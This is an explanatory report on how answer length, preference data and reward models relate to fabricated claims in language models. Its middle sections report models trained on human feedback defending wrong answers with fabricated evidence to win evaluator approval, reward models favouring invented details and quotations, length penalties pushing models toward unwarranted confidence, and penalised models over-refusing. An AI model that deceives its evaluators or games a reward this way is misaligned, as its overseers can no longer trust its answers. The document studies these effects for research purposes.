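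*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which is mainly about detecting hallucinations, includes an apparently contradictory result. When the prompt asked for a certain length and structure, and output was limited to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), the hallucination rates of two chat models on LongFact fell from 83.6% to 12.3% and from 72.8% to 14.8%. The rate for a base model that didn't follow the instruction barely changed. But the prompt altered both the length and the structure of the answers, so it's unclear which change mattered. To measure the effect of length, an experimenter should change only the requested length in the prompt.

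Newer models still fabricate content. On *HalluHard* (2026), a set of difficult multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and code, GPT-5.2 in thinking mode had an average hallucination rate of 53.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 had 60.0%. With web search, the rates were 38.2% and 30.2%. The benchmark does not vary answer length, but it shows that these models still reach the limit of what they can reliably say, where the effect of length should be strongest.

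### One question or forty claims

A model writing a biography can choose facts it is likely to get right, whereas a user who asks a single factual question chooses the fact. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, tested a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on several kinds of question before training it further. On LongFact's open-ended prompts, 89.9% of its claims were correct. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it answered 2.7% correctly and 70.6% wrongly. The two sets cover different subjects, and SimpleQA is meant to be hard, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of length. But it shows that a model can be mostly correct in long answers and still have large gaps in its knowledge. A model that chooses its facts can also get most of them wrong, as only 28.7% of Qwen3-4B's claims in biographies were correct.

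When a model can't answer a single question, such as when Marta Helvig died, it can tell the user so. In a biography, it can leave out her death without comment, and the reader can't tell whether the model lacked the date or left it out as unimportant. Such omissions let a long answer avoid false claims, but they also make it hard to notice when the answer includes too little.

But a long answer is more likely than a short one to contain at least one error. If claims are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, a 10-claim answer is entirely correct about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and a 40-claim answer about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰).

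Real errors are correlated, because a model is much more accurate on some subjects than on others. The last column of this table uses an assumed reliability of 99.5% for claims on half of all subjects and 90.5% for claims on the other half, which still averages 95%.

| Claims in the answer | Expected false claims | Wholly right, every subject at 95% | Wholly right, half at 99.5% and half at 90.5% |
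|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 60% | 66% |
| 40 | 2.0 | 13% | 42% |

At a given precision, clustered errors produce the same expected number of false claims as independent errors, but in fewer answers. Wang and colleagues' results appear to fit this pattern. Qwen3-4B made 22.6 claims per answer on LongFact, with 89.9% precision. If errors were independent, about 9% of answers would be wholly right, but 38% were. Part of the difference arises because Wang and colleagues count a refusal as wholly right and because answers vary in length, but these probably don't explain all of it.

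*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a small study of ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM answering questions about documents, fits the same pattern. Its averages imply about 31 hallucinations in 40 answers. If these had been spread at random, about 54% of the answers would have contained at least one, but only 30% did.

This clustering is compatible with the near-zero coefficients for Zhao and colleagues' biographies, because their formula compares each claim with the average of its own biography and so doesn't measure differences between subjects. By limiting length only for poorly known subjects, a developer could remove many of the false claims while losing less useful detail than with a limit on every answer.

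### The same fact, alone and in a long answer

The cleanest way to compare short and long answers is to ask for the same fact in both. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) did this in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They wrote 3,000 questions about 600 Wikipedia subjects, half popular and half obscure, with the help of OpenAI's o3-mini, and checked the questions by hand. Sixteen open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, answered each question alone and again as part of a five-part question about the subject. The researchers told the models to give only the information requested, so padding should have had little effect.

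Every model except the two smallest was more accurate when asked a question on its own than in a longer answer. In 73% to 78% of cases, the two answers were both right or both wrong, and every model had more pairs that were both wrong than both right. A model that gets both wrong probably lacks the fact. In most of the remaining cases, the model was right when asked the question alone and wrong in the longer answer, so it could produce the fact but failed to, much as GPT-4o did with the judge's appointment.

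In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth, about five points per position. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing burden of handling several requests at once. The order of the questions may also contribute. If o3-mini tended to put the central fact about a subject first and finer details last, the fifth question would be harder even when asked alone.

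They also report momentum within an answer. Accuracy rose to 57% after four correct facts in a row, from a baseline of 30%, and fell to 24% after three wrong ones, from 45%. This seems to contradict the finding that errors in a biography hardly spread.

Differences between subjects could produce nearly the same figures even if no answer affected the next. Suppose that were so, and a model got 60% of questions right on half the subjects and 20% right on the other half. Its accuracy would be about 25% after three wrong answers, 33% after a wrong answer and 50% after a right one. After four right answers it would be 60%, because such runs would occur almost entirely on the easy subjects. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with planted errors is better evidence of whether one answer affects the next, because it compares two continuations about the same person.

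To look for a cause inside the models, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues switched off components of four small Qwen models one at a time and recorded which ones each answer depended on. When a model gave a fact correctly in both its short and long answers, the components behind the two answers overlapped somewhat more than when only one answer was correct (31.6% against 27.2%). A classifier given six measures of similarity could tell these two cases apart about three-quarters of the time, compared with half for guessing. This suggests that a model may retrieve the same fact differently in a long answer, but it does not explain why retrieval sometimes fails.

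The results conflict with the long-context test on GPT-4o, where several hundred words of earlier text did no harm. The models here are much smaller and had to meet five separate requests, whereas GPT-4o chose which facts about a career to include. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on a leading model, though it would be easy to do. A developer could take claims from a model's long answers, turn each into a question and ask it alone. If the model then corrects a false claim, that suggests it had trouble retrieving the fact. If it repeats the claim or declines to answer, that suggests it doesn't know the fact.

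### Guessing on short questions

Models also fabricate in very short answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, as a day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A preference for long answers can hardly explain these errors, since each answer needed only five characters.

Their explanation is the test-scoring incentive described earlier. They also show that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probability the model assigns to each possible answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, on which admitting ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains fabrications.

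They propose to put a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). An answer with probability p of being right then earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper gives 2, apparently a slip). The careful rater in the earlier illustration, whose threshold was also 0.75, was in effect applying this rule. By repeating a test with several thresholds, an evaluator can also see whether a model abstains more as the penalty rises.

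The result describes which answers score best, but it does not show that developers' benchmarks have taught models to guess. Models vary greatly in how often they guess. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) asked short questions beyond the models' knowledge and measured how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of refusing. The rate was 98% to 99% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, but only 3% to 4% for its small GPT-5 models. Claude models averaged 11%. Evidently a developer can train a model to abstain even while most public tests reward guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that giving moderate credit for "I don't know" during training reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

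The argument is harder to apply to long answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a biography with one or more falsehoods could count as an error, though they think it more natural to consider how many it contains. If any falsehood made the whole biography an error, a model would still have no reason to refuse, but it would score best by saying as little as the grader allowed. A grader would reward a padded biography only if it gave credit for additional claims and overlooked many of the false ones. Right-or-wrong tests therefore explain an invented birthday in a short answer better than they explain an invented medal in a long biography.

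### When brevity adds errors

For some questions, a true answer has to be longer. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Giskard, tested 17 models on questions with false premises, many taken from satirical websites. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National wins the elections. In the benchmark's example of a bad answer, a model names Italy and describes a confidential agreement between the French and Italian governments.

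The models answered under neutral instructions and under instructions to be brief, each worded in several ways. Three other models judged the answers by majority vote. When told to be brief, 11 of the 17 models were significantly worse at resisting the misinformation, and the largest drop was 20%.

In Giskard's own account of the results, *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Dora (2025) suggests that a good rebuttal takes space, so a model told to be brief gives a short false answer instead. This is plausible for a conspiracy theory that needs explaining, but less convincing for the question about France, where "No country has announced such a plan" would be enough. An instruction to answer in a few words may also lead a model to give the kind of answer requested, such as the name of a country. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

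Neither explanation conflicts with the length effect, because a 100-word biography of a real person has plenty of room for accurate claims and no false premise to correct. Models probably still have this weakness, since Giskard (2025) reported in December that newer models had stopped improving at resisting misinformation. A developer who shortens answers to reduce fabrication should add questions with false premises to the evaluation and word the length limit so that the model always has room to reject the premise in a sentence.

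## Finding and correcting length bias in preference data and reward models

A developer who suspects that preference training is making answers longer and less accurate can examine the preference data and the reward model before training anything. The developer first looks at length alone, then compares the reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt, and finally fact-checks the preferred and rejected answers. Researchers have focused on the first two steps, so the evidence on verbosity is much stronger than the evidence on fabrication.

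### Picking the longer answer

The simplest test for length bias is to ignore the answers' content and count how often raters preferred the longer answer in a pair. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that raters preferred the longer answer in 58% of test pairs from Anthropic's HH data. HH is a public set of human choices between chatbot answers.

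*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) collects similar estimates from other work. In one, Findeis and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose answers on the principle that longer is better. Its choices matched 57.1% of the human labels from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous models, and 57.7% of those from PRISM, another collection of human ratings.

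With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so 58% is clearly above chance. But it is weak evidence of length bias, because the longer answer may often have been better.

A reward model can turn this mild skew into a stronger one. Zhao, Cai and colleagues split their test pairs by whether raters had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. An ordinary reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the raters on 80.7% of the first group and 56.9% of the second. One built on Gemma2-9B agreed on 80.9% and 47.6%, so a coin toss would have done better when the shorter answer was preferred. If no pairs are of equal length, the Qwen reward model picked the longer answer in

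$$0.58 \times 0.807 + 0.42 \times (1-0.569) \approx 65\%$$

of all pairs, and the Gemma one in 69%. A reward model that agreed with raters on 70% of both groups would have picked it in only 53%. Whatever the raters' reasons for preferring longer answers, these reward models were using length as a shortcut.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) plotted a reward model's scores for 4,000 answers against the answers' length and found a strong upward trend. In Zhao, Cai and colleagues' later plots, the score rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped.

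Plots like these pool answers to different prompts, which can mislead. A question about photosynthesis draws longer answers than a question about a capital city, and the reward model may simply give higher scores on science questions. Preference training never uses that difference, because it only compares answers to the same prompt. A better statistic takes several answers $y_i$ to each of n prompts, correlates reward with length within each prompt x, and averages the results:

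$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\operatorname{corr}_i\big(r(x,y_i),\ \text{length}(y_i)\big).$$

Lamparth and colleagues calculated the correlation between answer length and reward for five reward models, using 64 answers to each prompt in AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. The absolute correlation averaged 0.316 when they pooled all the prompts, but only 0.103 among answers to the same prompt. One model slightly favoured shorter answers.

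They also tested a correction from Huang and colleagues (2025), which fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. The pooled correlation fell to 0.037, so a developer who looked only at the pooled plot would have thought the bias was gone, but the average correlation within prompts rose to 0.116. After the correction, four of the five reward models gave higher scores to shorter answers on AlpacaEval, while all five gave higher scores to longer answers on a set of maths problems.

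### Fact-checking the pairs

Neither of these measurements involves checking facts. To find out whether the labels reward fabrication, the developer can draw a random sample of pairs on factual questions, run both answers through a claim checker and count the false claims in each. Where the counts differ, the key figure is how often the preferred answer has more false claims. Checking 300 pairs costs about $42 at BAFE's price of seven cents an answer, or about $2,400 with human checkers at the price Min and colleagues paid per biography.

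The developer should then repeat the count on pairs whose answers are nearly the same length, say within 10%. These made-up results show why both counts matter:

| Preferred answer has more false claims, all pairs | The same, at matched length | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 50% | Raters prefer longer answers, which contain more false claims |
| 57% | 57% | Raters prefer something else that accompanies invention, such as confident detail |
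| 43% | 43% | Raters penalise false claims, so the cause probably lies elsewhere |

Correcting length bias would help in the first case but not in the second, where the developer would need to change the labels. Pairs of matched length are scarce in a random sample, so it is worth selecting them on purpose. With 60 such pairs, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, too wide to distinguish 57% from 50%, and with 800 it is about 3.5 points. If some pairs compare answers from different models, the developer should also look separately at pairs from a single model, because a stronger model may write answers that are both longer and more accurate.

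Reward models can be tested in a similar way. Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested Qwen3-4B, rewrote answers without changing their length and compared the reward model's scores with a leading language model's judgements. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used open reward model, favoured 10 of 17 candidate attributes that the judge rated unfavourably. These included invented supporting details, a fabricated quotation attributed to a named official, and triple spaces between words.

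This is direct evidence that a reward model can favour fabrication even when length is constant, the case in the second row of the table. However, the evidence comes from one reward model tested on five synthetic prompt topics, and Wang and colleagues caution that a model trained on such rewards will not necessarily learn every bias in them.

### What raters and judges respond to

Two early studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested old models, but later work on length bias builds on them. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found on three datasets that reinforcement learning from human feedback relied "to a surprising extent" on making answers longer. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Hosking and colleagues (2024) found that raters were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers, whether the researchers manipulated the tone or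 only measured it.

The detection rate (d in the earlier illustration) therefore depends partly on how the model phrases a claim, so a model can lower d without becoming more accurate.

Wen and colleagues (2025), also summarised by Lamparth and colleagues, found that models trained on human feedback learned to defend wrong answers with fabricated or selectively chosen evidence. Evaluators working under time limits approved of the answers more often, although correctness barely changed. The study concerns persuasive evidence in general, so it does not show that length alone makes readers more confident.

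Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate an answer's length from the information the answer carries. They treat the quality of an answer as the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse, and does not depend on length. Information mass is measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer a reader could not have predicted from the question.

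GPT-4 wrote answers under different instructions and judged them against its ordinary answers, which had a win rate of 50% by definition. Pasting the same answer three times added length but no information, and lowered its win rate below 50%. GPT-4 preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones, and ordinary ones to concise ones. A prompt that asked for relevant, logical and richly detailed answers raised its win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70.16%.

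These results are good evidence that the judge was rewarding information rather than length itself, since it penalised plain repetition. Rewarding information offers little protection against fabrication, because by this measure an invented medal adds as much information as a real one. Hu and colleagues tested deliberately flawed answers that were biased, contradictory, illogical, verbose or abusive, but they did not test answers with a planted, plausible false fact, which is the flaw a judge is most likely to miss. GPT-4's preferences may also differ from people's, and Lamparth and colleagues cite several studies in which human and model judges responded differently to length.

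### From a small skew to answers twice as long

Reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference for length into a large change in behaviour. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO on prompts from Chatbot Arena, with and without a correction described below. This table shows their scores and average response lengths on two sets of chat prompts, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

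| Model | Arena-Hard score | Arena-Hard tokens | AlpacaEval score | AlpacaEval tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Standard GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GRPO with the correction | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Standard GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| GRPO with the correction | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

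Standard GRPO roughly doubled the length of the 8B model's answers. The corrected version scored slightly higher at almost the original length, so the improvement did not come from the extra text. Standard GRPO nearly tripled the length of the 4B model's AlpacaEval answers and lowered the score.

The reward model in these runs was the same Skywork model that favoured invented details. Lamparth and colleagues found that its scores had a correlation of only 0.134 with answer length within prompts. When they ran GRPO with it and no correction, a Llama model's answers grew only from 192 to 204 tokens. That run lasted 600 steps and cut answers off at 256 tokens, which left little room for growth. The same reward model can therefore double answer length in one training run and barely change it in another, so auditing the reward model cannot replace measuring the trained model's answers.

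Li and colleagues' main results are scores and token counts, which do not measure fabrication. Testing whether preference training lowers factual precision would require a separate experiment.

### Corrections and their costs

The most direct correction is to discard pairs until raters prefer the longer answer as often as the shorter one in those that remain. Singhal and colleagues tried this. Lamparth and colleagues report that the reward model's agreement with raters then fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance, on WebGPT, a dataset of answers written with the help of web searches. It fell by 8.1 and 6.9 points on the other two datasets. One possible reason is that length was most of what the reward model had learned.

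When Bu and colleagues (2025) balanced the same WebGPT data, agreement fell by only 3.2 points. But the chatbot they then trained wrote very short answers, and with GPT-4o as the judge, it won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%.

Other methods keep all the pairs and give length a separate part of the reward model, which the developer removes before using the scores. Shen and colleagues trained a small model alongside the main one and added noise to its input so that it could learn little beyond length. ODIN (2024) puts two outputs, or heads, on one reward model and trains one to follow length and the other to ignore it. FiMi-RM, by Zhao, Cai and colleagues, uses a small network to learn the curve that relates reward to length, then trains the reward model to be uncorrelated with that curve.

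Zhao, Cai and colleagues compared several of these corrections on the HH test pairs. Each cell lists the Qwen reward model's result first and the Gemma reward model's second. The last column repeats the earlier calculation.

| Reward model | Agreement when raters chose the longer answer | Agreement when they chose the shorter | Overall agreement | Picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% / 80.9% | 56.9% / 47.6% | 70.1% / 66.4% | 65% / 69% |
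| Length penalty | 79.8% / 79.4% | 59.0% / 51.8% | 70.5% / 67.3% | 63% / 66% |
| ODIN | 78.6% / 76.8% | 59.5% / 56.7% | 70.1% / 67.8% | 63% / 63% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% / 69.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% | 69.8% / 67.3% | 57% / 54% |

FiMi-RM removed most of the imbalance with almost no loss of overall agreement. In DPO training with labels from the Qwen reward model, it shortened answers from 254 tokens to 174 and raised the length-adjusted win rate from 58.6% to 62.2%. ODIN's developers found that it had an advantage at matched length. Lamparth and colleagues note that Bu and colleagues found no advantage when they rebuilt ODIN, but that comparison did not match lengths.

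An even simpler method is a length penalty, in which the developer subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token. The optimiser can then raise the reward by cutting text, regardless of the text's quality. Li and colleagues found that the quality score fell at every penalty strength they tried.

The earlier illustration suggests what such a penalty might do to false claims. If the rater there also takes off k points per claim for length, the average gain from a claim with probability p of being true becomes

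$$1-k-5d(1-p).$$

With d = 0.2, the gain is p − k, so under a penalty of half a point, adding any claim less than 50% likely to be true lowers the expected reward. That penalty would remove the ten doubtful claims in the earlier example, each 30% likely to be true, and keep the twenty reliable ones. If the rater notices no falsehoods, d = 0 and the gain is 1 − k for every claim, true or false. A length penalty can therefore selectively remove fabricated claims only when the reward already detects some of them.

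DPO has no explicit reward to adjust, so Park and colleagues (2024) added a term for the difference in length between the two answers, so that the model learns less from pairs where the chosen answer is longer. Lamparth and colleagues report that in Park and colleagues' evaluation on summaries, the win rate at one setting fell from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues describe the fall as not statistically significant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is. Each setting had only one training run, so the effect on win rate remains uncertain.

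Li and colleagues' correction multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

$$\hat R = \frac{R}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}.$$

R is the original reward, ℓ is the answer's length, $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the answers to that prompt, and α sets the strength of the penalty and is 0.33 in their work. An answer of average length has its reward divided by 1.33, and one twice as long has its reward divided by 1.66. The longer answer therefore needs an original reward about 25% higher to match the shorter one. An answer with a reward of zero gains nothing from being short, which removes the shortcut that the fixed penalty creates.

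The drawback is having to choose α. At α = 1, answers became much shorter, but the model improved little over its starting point. The original reward still comes from the same reward model, so a short answer with an undetected fabrication keeps its advantage over a short answer without one.

The reported results for all these corrections cover agreement with raters, win rates, benchmark scores and length, but not the number of false claims in the trained model's answers. To show that a correction does more than shorten answers, the developer would have to show that it raises factual precision when answer length is held constant.

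### When the pressure moves elsewhere

Correcting one bias can strengthen another, an effect Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and the Skywork reward model, subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens, and did four runs for each value of λ. They tested the models on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions, and TriviaQA, which has short factual questions. They also asked each model how confident it was in its TriviaQA answers.

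| | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With the strongest penalty, answers were 17% shorter and accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 points, while confidence rose. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points. The model without a penalty matched the original model's accuracy, so the penalty caused the decline.

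Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that hedging takes words. Reward models tend to score confident answers above hedged ones, even when the hedged answer is correct. When a model is penalized for length, dropping its hedges can both reduce the penalty and raise its score from the reward model.

That explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, because a model can drop "I think" and still give the same answer. Accuracy may have fallen because the shorter answers left out useful reasoning, or because the model refused more questions, though Lamparth and colleagues did not measure refusals and consider an increase unlikely. The accuracy estimate for λ = 8 is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 52%. The penalty was also the fixed, subtractive kind that damaged quality in Li and colleagues' tests with the same reward model. A multiplicative correction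 might avoid the problem, but Li and colleagues' main results do not include confidence or factual accuracy.

This experiment comes closer than the others to measuring fabrication, because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false claim. It does not show what happened in long answers, where the penalised models may have said too little.

Other evidence suggests that pressure on length can also make models more cautious. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Miao and colleagues (2025) in which models trained with a length penalty became over-cautious and refused too much, although the study did not compare their refusals with those of an unpenalised model. Wu and colleagues (2023) used separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. When they gave relevance more weight, answers became shorter and the factuality and completeness scores fell. Those scores came from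 the reward models used in training, so they are only rough evidence about false claims.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. In the proof, only the starting model changes, while the reward model, the correction and the test data stay the same. The trained model improves in some cases and gets worse in others, because different starting models lead the training towards answers that are not in the test data.

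A developer therefore has to test the trained model's answers and measure several features besides length. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. Five lowered quality in at least one setting. Another twelve reported better quality but did not check adequately for changes in other features, and no study measured the trained model's confidence.

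### Prompts that call for length

Removing every link between reward and length would also be a mistake. A request for a detailed history of a war deserves a longer answer than a request for its dates, and raters who prefer the longer history may be right. Zhao, Cai and colleagues concede that human preferences may depend partly on length. Bu and colleagues measured the harm caused by ignoring this. According to Lamparth and colleagues, both balanced pairs and a separate length head more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer.

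Bu and colleagues' own method keeps the length head and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. GPT-4o preferred the resulting model's answers in 37% of comparisons and the ordinary model's in 28%. Answer length was 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the ordinary model. These results come from a single training run and, again, don't measure false claims.

Fact-checked answers would allow a more precise target than zero correlation with length. Suppose the developer has checked several answers to each prompt, and each answer has F supported claims, N false claims and W words. The reward can then be fitted as

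$$r = a_x + bF + cN + eW,$$

where $a_x$ is a separate constant for each prompt. A good reward model would have b above zero, c clearly below zero and e near zero. It would still give longer answers higher scores when the extra length contained true claims, and would give no credit for words alone. If c is near zero or positive, the reward model is failing to penalise inventions, and correcting e will not fix that. Long answers usually contain more claims of both kinds, so the developer needs many answers per prompt, some of them written to be long with few claims or short with many, to estimate the three effects separately.

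## Testing whether preference training adds false claims

That regression shows how a reward model scores fabricated claims. The developer has to compare one model's answers before and after preference training to find out whether training on those scores adds false claims.

### How to run the comparison

The developer saves a copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning, applies preference training to the original, and gives both versions the same factual prompts. A claim checker counts the true and false claims in each answer, and the developer calculates what share of the added claims are true, as with the 500-word biographies earlier. If this share is lower than the model's precision before preference training, the added claims have made its answers less accurate overall.

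Both versions should answer at their usual length and again at matched lengths. If the extra false claims disappear at matched length, training added them by making the model write longer answers. If they remain, training also made the model more likely to invent things in answers of the same length.

Neither result proves that a preference for long answers was responsible, because the preferred answers may also have contained unfamiliar facts. To rule that out, the developer needs to train the same starting copy of the model a second time, on the same candidate answers, with labels that don't favour length. It also helps if the model wrote all the candidates itself, since its own answers are unlikely to contain facts that are new to it. No published study appears to have done all of this, but several have done parts of it.

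### Llama-2 before and after DPO

Lin and colleagues, who developed FLAME in 2024, provide the most detailed counts. They used Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta that is long out of date, so its absolute error rates are only of historical interest.

They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 prompts with human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. The fine-tuned model then wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 new prompts and graded them itself from 1 to 5. They paired its highest- and lowest-graded answers to each prompt for DPO. The grading instructions gave points for relevance, addressing the question comprehensively and an engaging answer that reflected expert knowledge, but none specifically for accuracy.

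On everyday instructions, a GPT-4 judge preferred the DPO-trained model to the same model before DPO in 72.9% of comparisons. The table shows how the model's claims changed on 183 biographies and two sets of mixed factual prompts, Alpaca Fact and FAVA. "False" means that FActScore marked the claim as unsupported.

| Prompts | Claims before DPO | Claims after DPO | Share of added claims that are true | Mean precision | Growth in length |
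|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 21.1 true, 26.8 false | 24.6 true, 35.0 false | 30% | 44.7% → 42.3% | 22% |
| Alpaca Fact | 16.7 true, 29.0 false | 22.9 true, 34.6 false | 53% | 38.6% → 41.6% | 64% |
| FAVA | 21.2 true, 25.8 false | 28.1 true, 26.8 false | 87% | 54.4% → 52.9% | 69% |

The biographies fit the suspicion that preference training adds false claims. With DPO, the average biography gained 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones, so about 30% of the added claims were true, compared with 44% of the claims before DPO. Accuracy probably suffered most for obscure people. For the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, the model wrote a fairly short biography before DPO and a detailed one with many errors afterwards. For the better-known actor Ji Sung, both versions were detailed and mostly correct.

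Another example shows why a grader might prefer the less accurate answer. Before DPO, the model responded to a request for actors who started on Broadway with a bare list of names that ended by repeating John Cusack, John C. Reilly and John Turturro over and over. After DPO, it gave a short career history for each actor, but it credited Meryl Streep, who had never won a Tony Award, with three of them.

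The other two sets are less clear. Alpaca Fact answers gained 5.6 false claims but also 6.2 true ones, and their precision rose. FAVA answers gained 6.9 true claims and only 1.0 false one, yet their mean precision fell. This is possible because the score is the average of each answer's own precision, so an answer with five claims counts as much as one with fifty. Two made-up answers show the effect:

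| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 5 of 5 claims true | 6 of 10 claims true |
| Long answer | 16 of 40 claims true | 24 of 45 claims true |
| All claims together | 21 of 45 (47%) | 30 of 55 (55%) |
| Mean of the two answers' precision | 70% | 57% |

There are nine more true claims and one more false claim, but the mean falls because the short answer got much worse. Something similar probably happened in FAVA. The pooled figure describes all the claims a model makes, while the mean describes a typical answer, so an evaluator should report both.

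Lin and colleagues did not control for answer length, and DPO lengthened the answers in all three sets. Accuracy suffered most in the biographies, even though they grew least. The other answers grew by about two-thirds, but the number of claims in them rose by only 26% on Alpaca Fact and 17% on FAVA, and the added claims were more accurate than the original ones. The push towards longer answers therefore did the most harm where the model had the fewest facts left to add.

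This DPO stage separates incentive from knowledge better than most designs, because the model wrote both answers in every pair, so the pairs introduced no outside facts. When Lin and colleagues instead chose pairs by factual precision, false claims fell from 26.8 to 23.9 per biography. The labels evidently mattered, although the second run also used fewer pairs and only factual prompts. The contrast does not show that the original labels rewarded length, because the grader may have scored the detailed answers higher for other qualities.

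### Unfamiliar facts as a rival cause

Supervised fine-tuning, which came before DPO, added more false claims than DPO did. Given five example biographies in the prompt, the original Llama-2 70B wrote biographies with 15.3 true and 13.5 false claims. Fine-tuning on the human-written answers raised these figures to 21.1 and 26.8, an increase of 13.3 false claims, compared with 8.2 from DPO.

Unfamiliar facts in the human answers could explain part of this increase. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own answers instead, its biographies contained 20.6 false claims. About seven of the 13.3 extra false claims therefore appeared even without human-written facts. The other six may come from unfamiliar facts or from the human writers' more detailed style.

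DPO did similar harm to a model trained on its own answers to factual prompts. Before DPO, the model made 19.9 true and 19.5 false claims per biography. DPO added 4.1 true claims and 9.2 false ones. About 31% of the added claims were true, almost the same share as in the previous test, so the harm from DPO did not depend on the human-written facts.

A smaller pilot study with Llama-2 7B shows how much harm training on unfamiliar facts can do. Lin and colleagues trained the model on biographies of about 500 people and tested it on 183 others. The same model had written some of the training biographies from memory and others with relevant passages added to its prompt. The added passages made those biographies much more accurate.

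| Version of Llama-2 7B | True claims | False claims | Mean precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, from memory | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1% |
| Original, with retrieved passages | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4% |
| Fine-tuned on biographies from memory | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9% |
| Fine-tuned on retrieval-backed biographies | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7% |
| DPO, choosing the more precise of its own biographies | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6% |
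| DPO, choosing retrieval-backed biographies over its own | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5% |

In the last run, the preferred biographies came from the more accurate source, yet the trained model made nearly 50% more false claims than the fine-tuned version it started from. When it wrote about new people, it no longer had the passages but was still just as specific.

A preference for detail can't easily explain this result. On the test prompts, the retrieval-backed biographies averaged 34.5 claims and those written from memory averaged 36.4, so the preferred source was slightly less detailed. Preference training can therefore add false claims without any length bias, and even when the preferred answers are more accurate.

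The gap between 41.6% and 23.5% overstates the effect of unfamiliar facts. The two DPO runs started from different fine-tuned models, and only one used pairs chosen directly by precision. The supervised runs, which have a gap of 2.2 points, are a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the source of the biographies.

Gekhman and colleagues controlled the share of unfamiliar facts more carefully, in supervised fine-tuning on short questions. They tested Google's PaLM 2-S on each question 170 times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then built training sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts. Across their runs, accuracy on new questions was approximately

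$$36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

per cent, where k and u are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model had learned so far.

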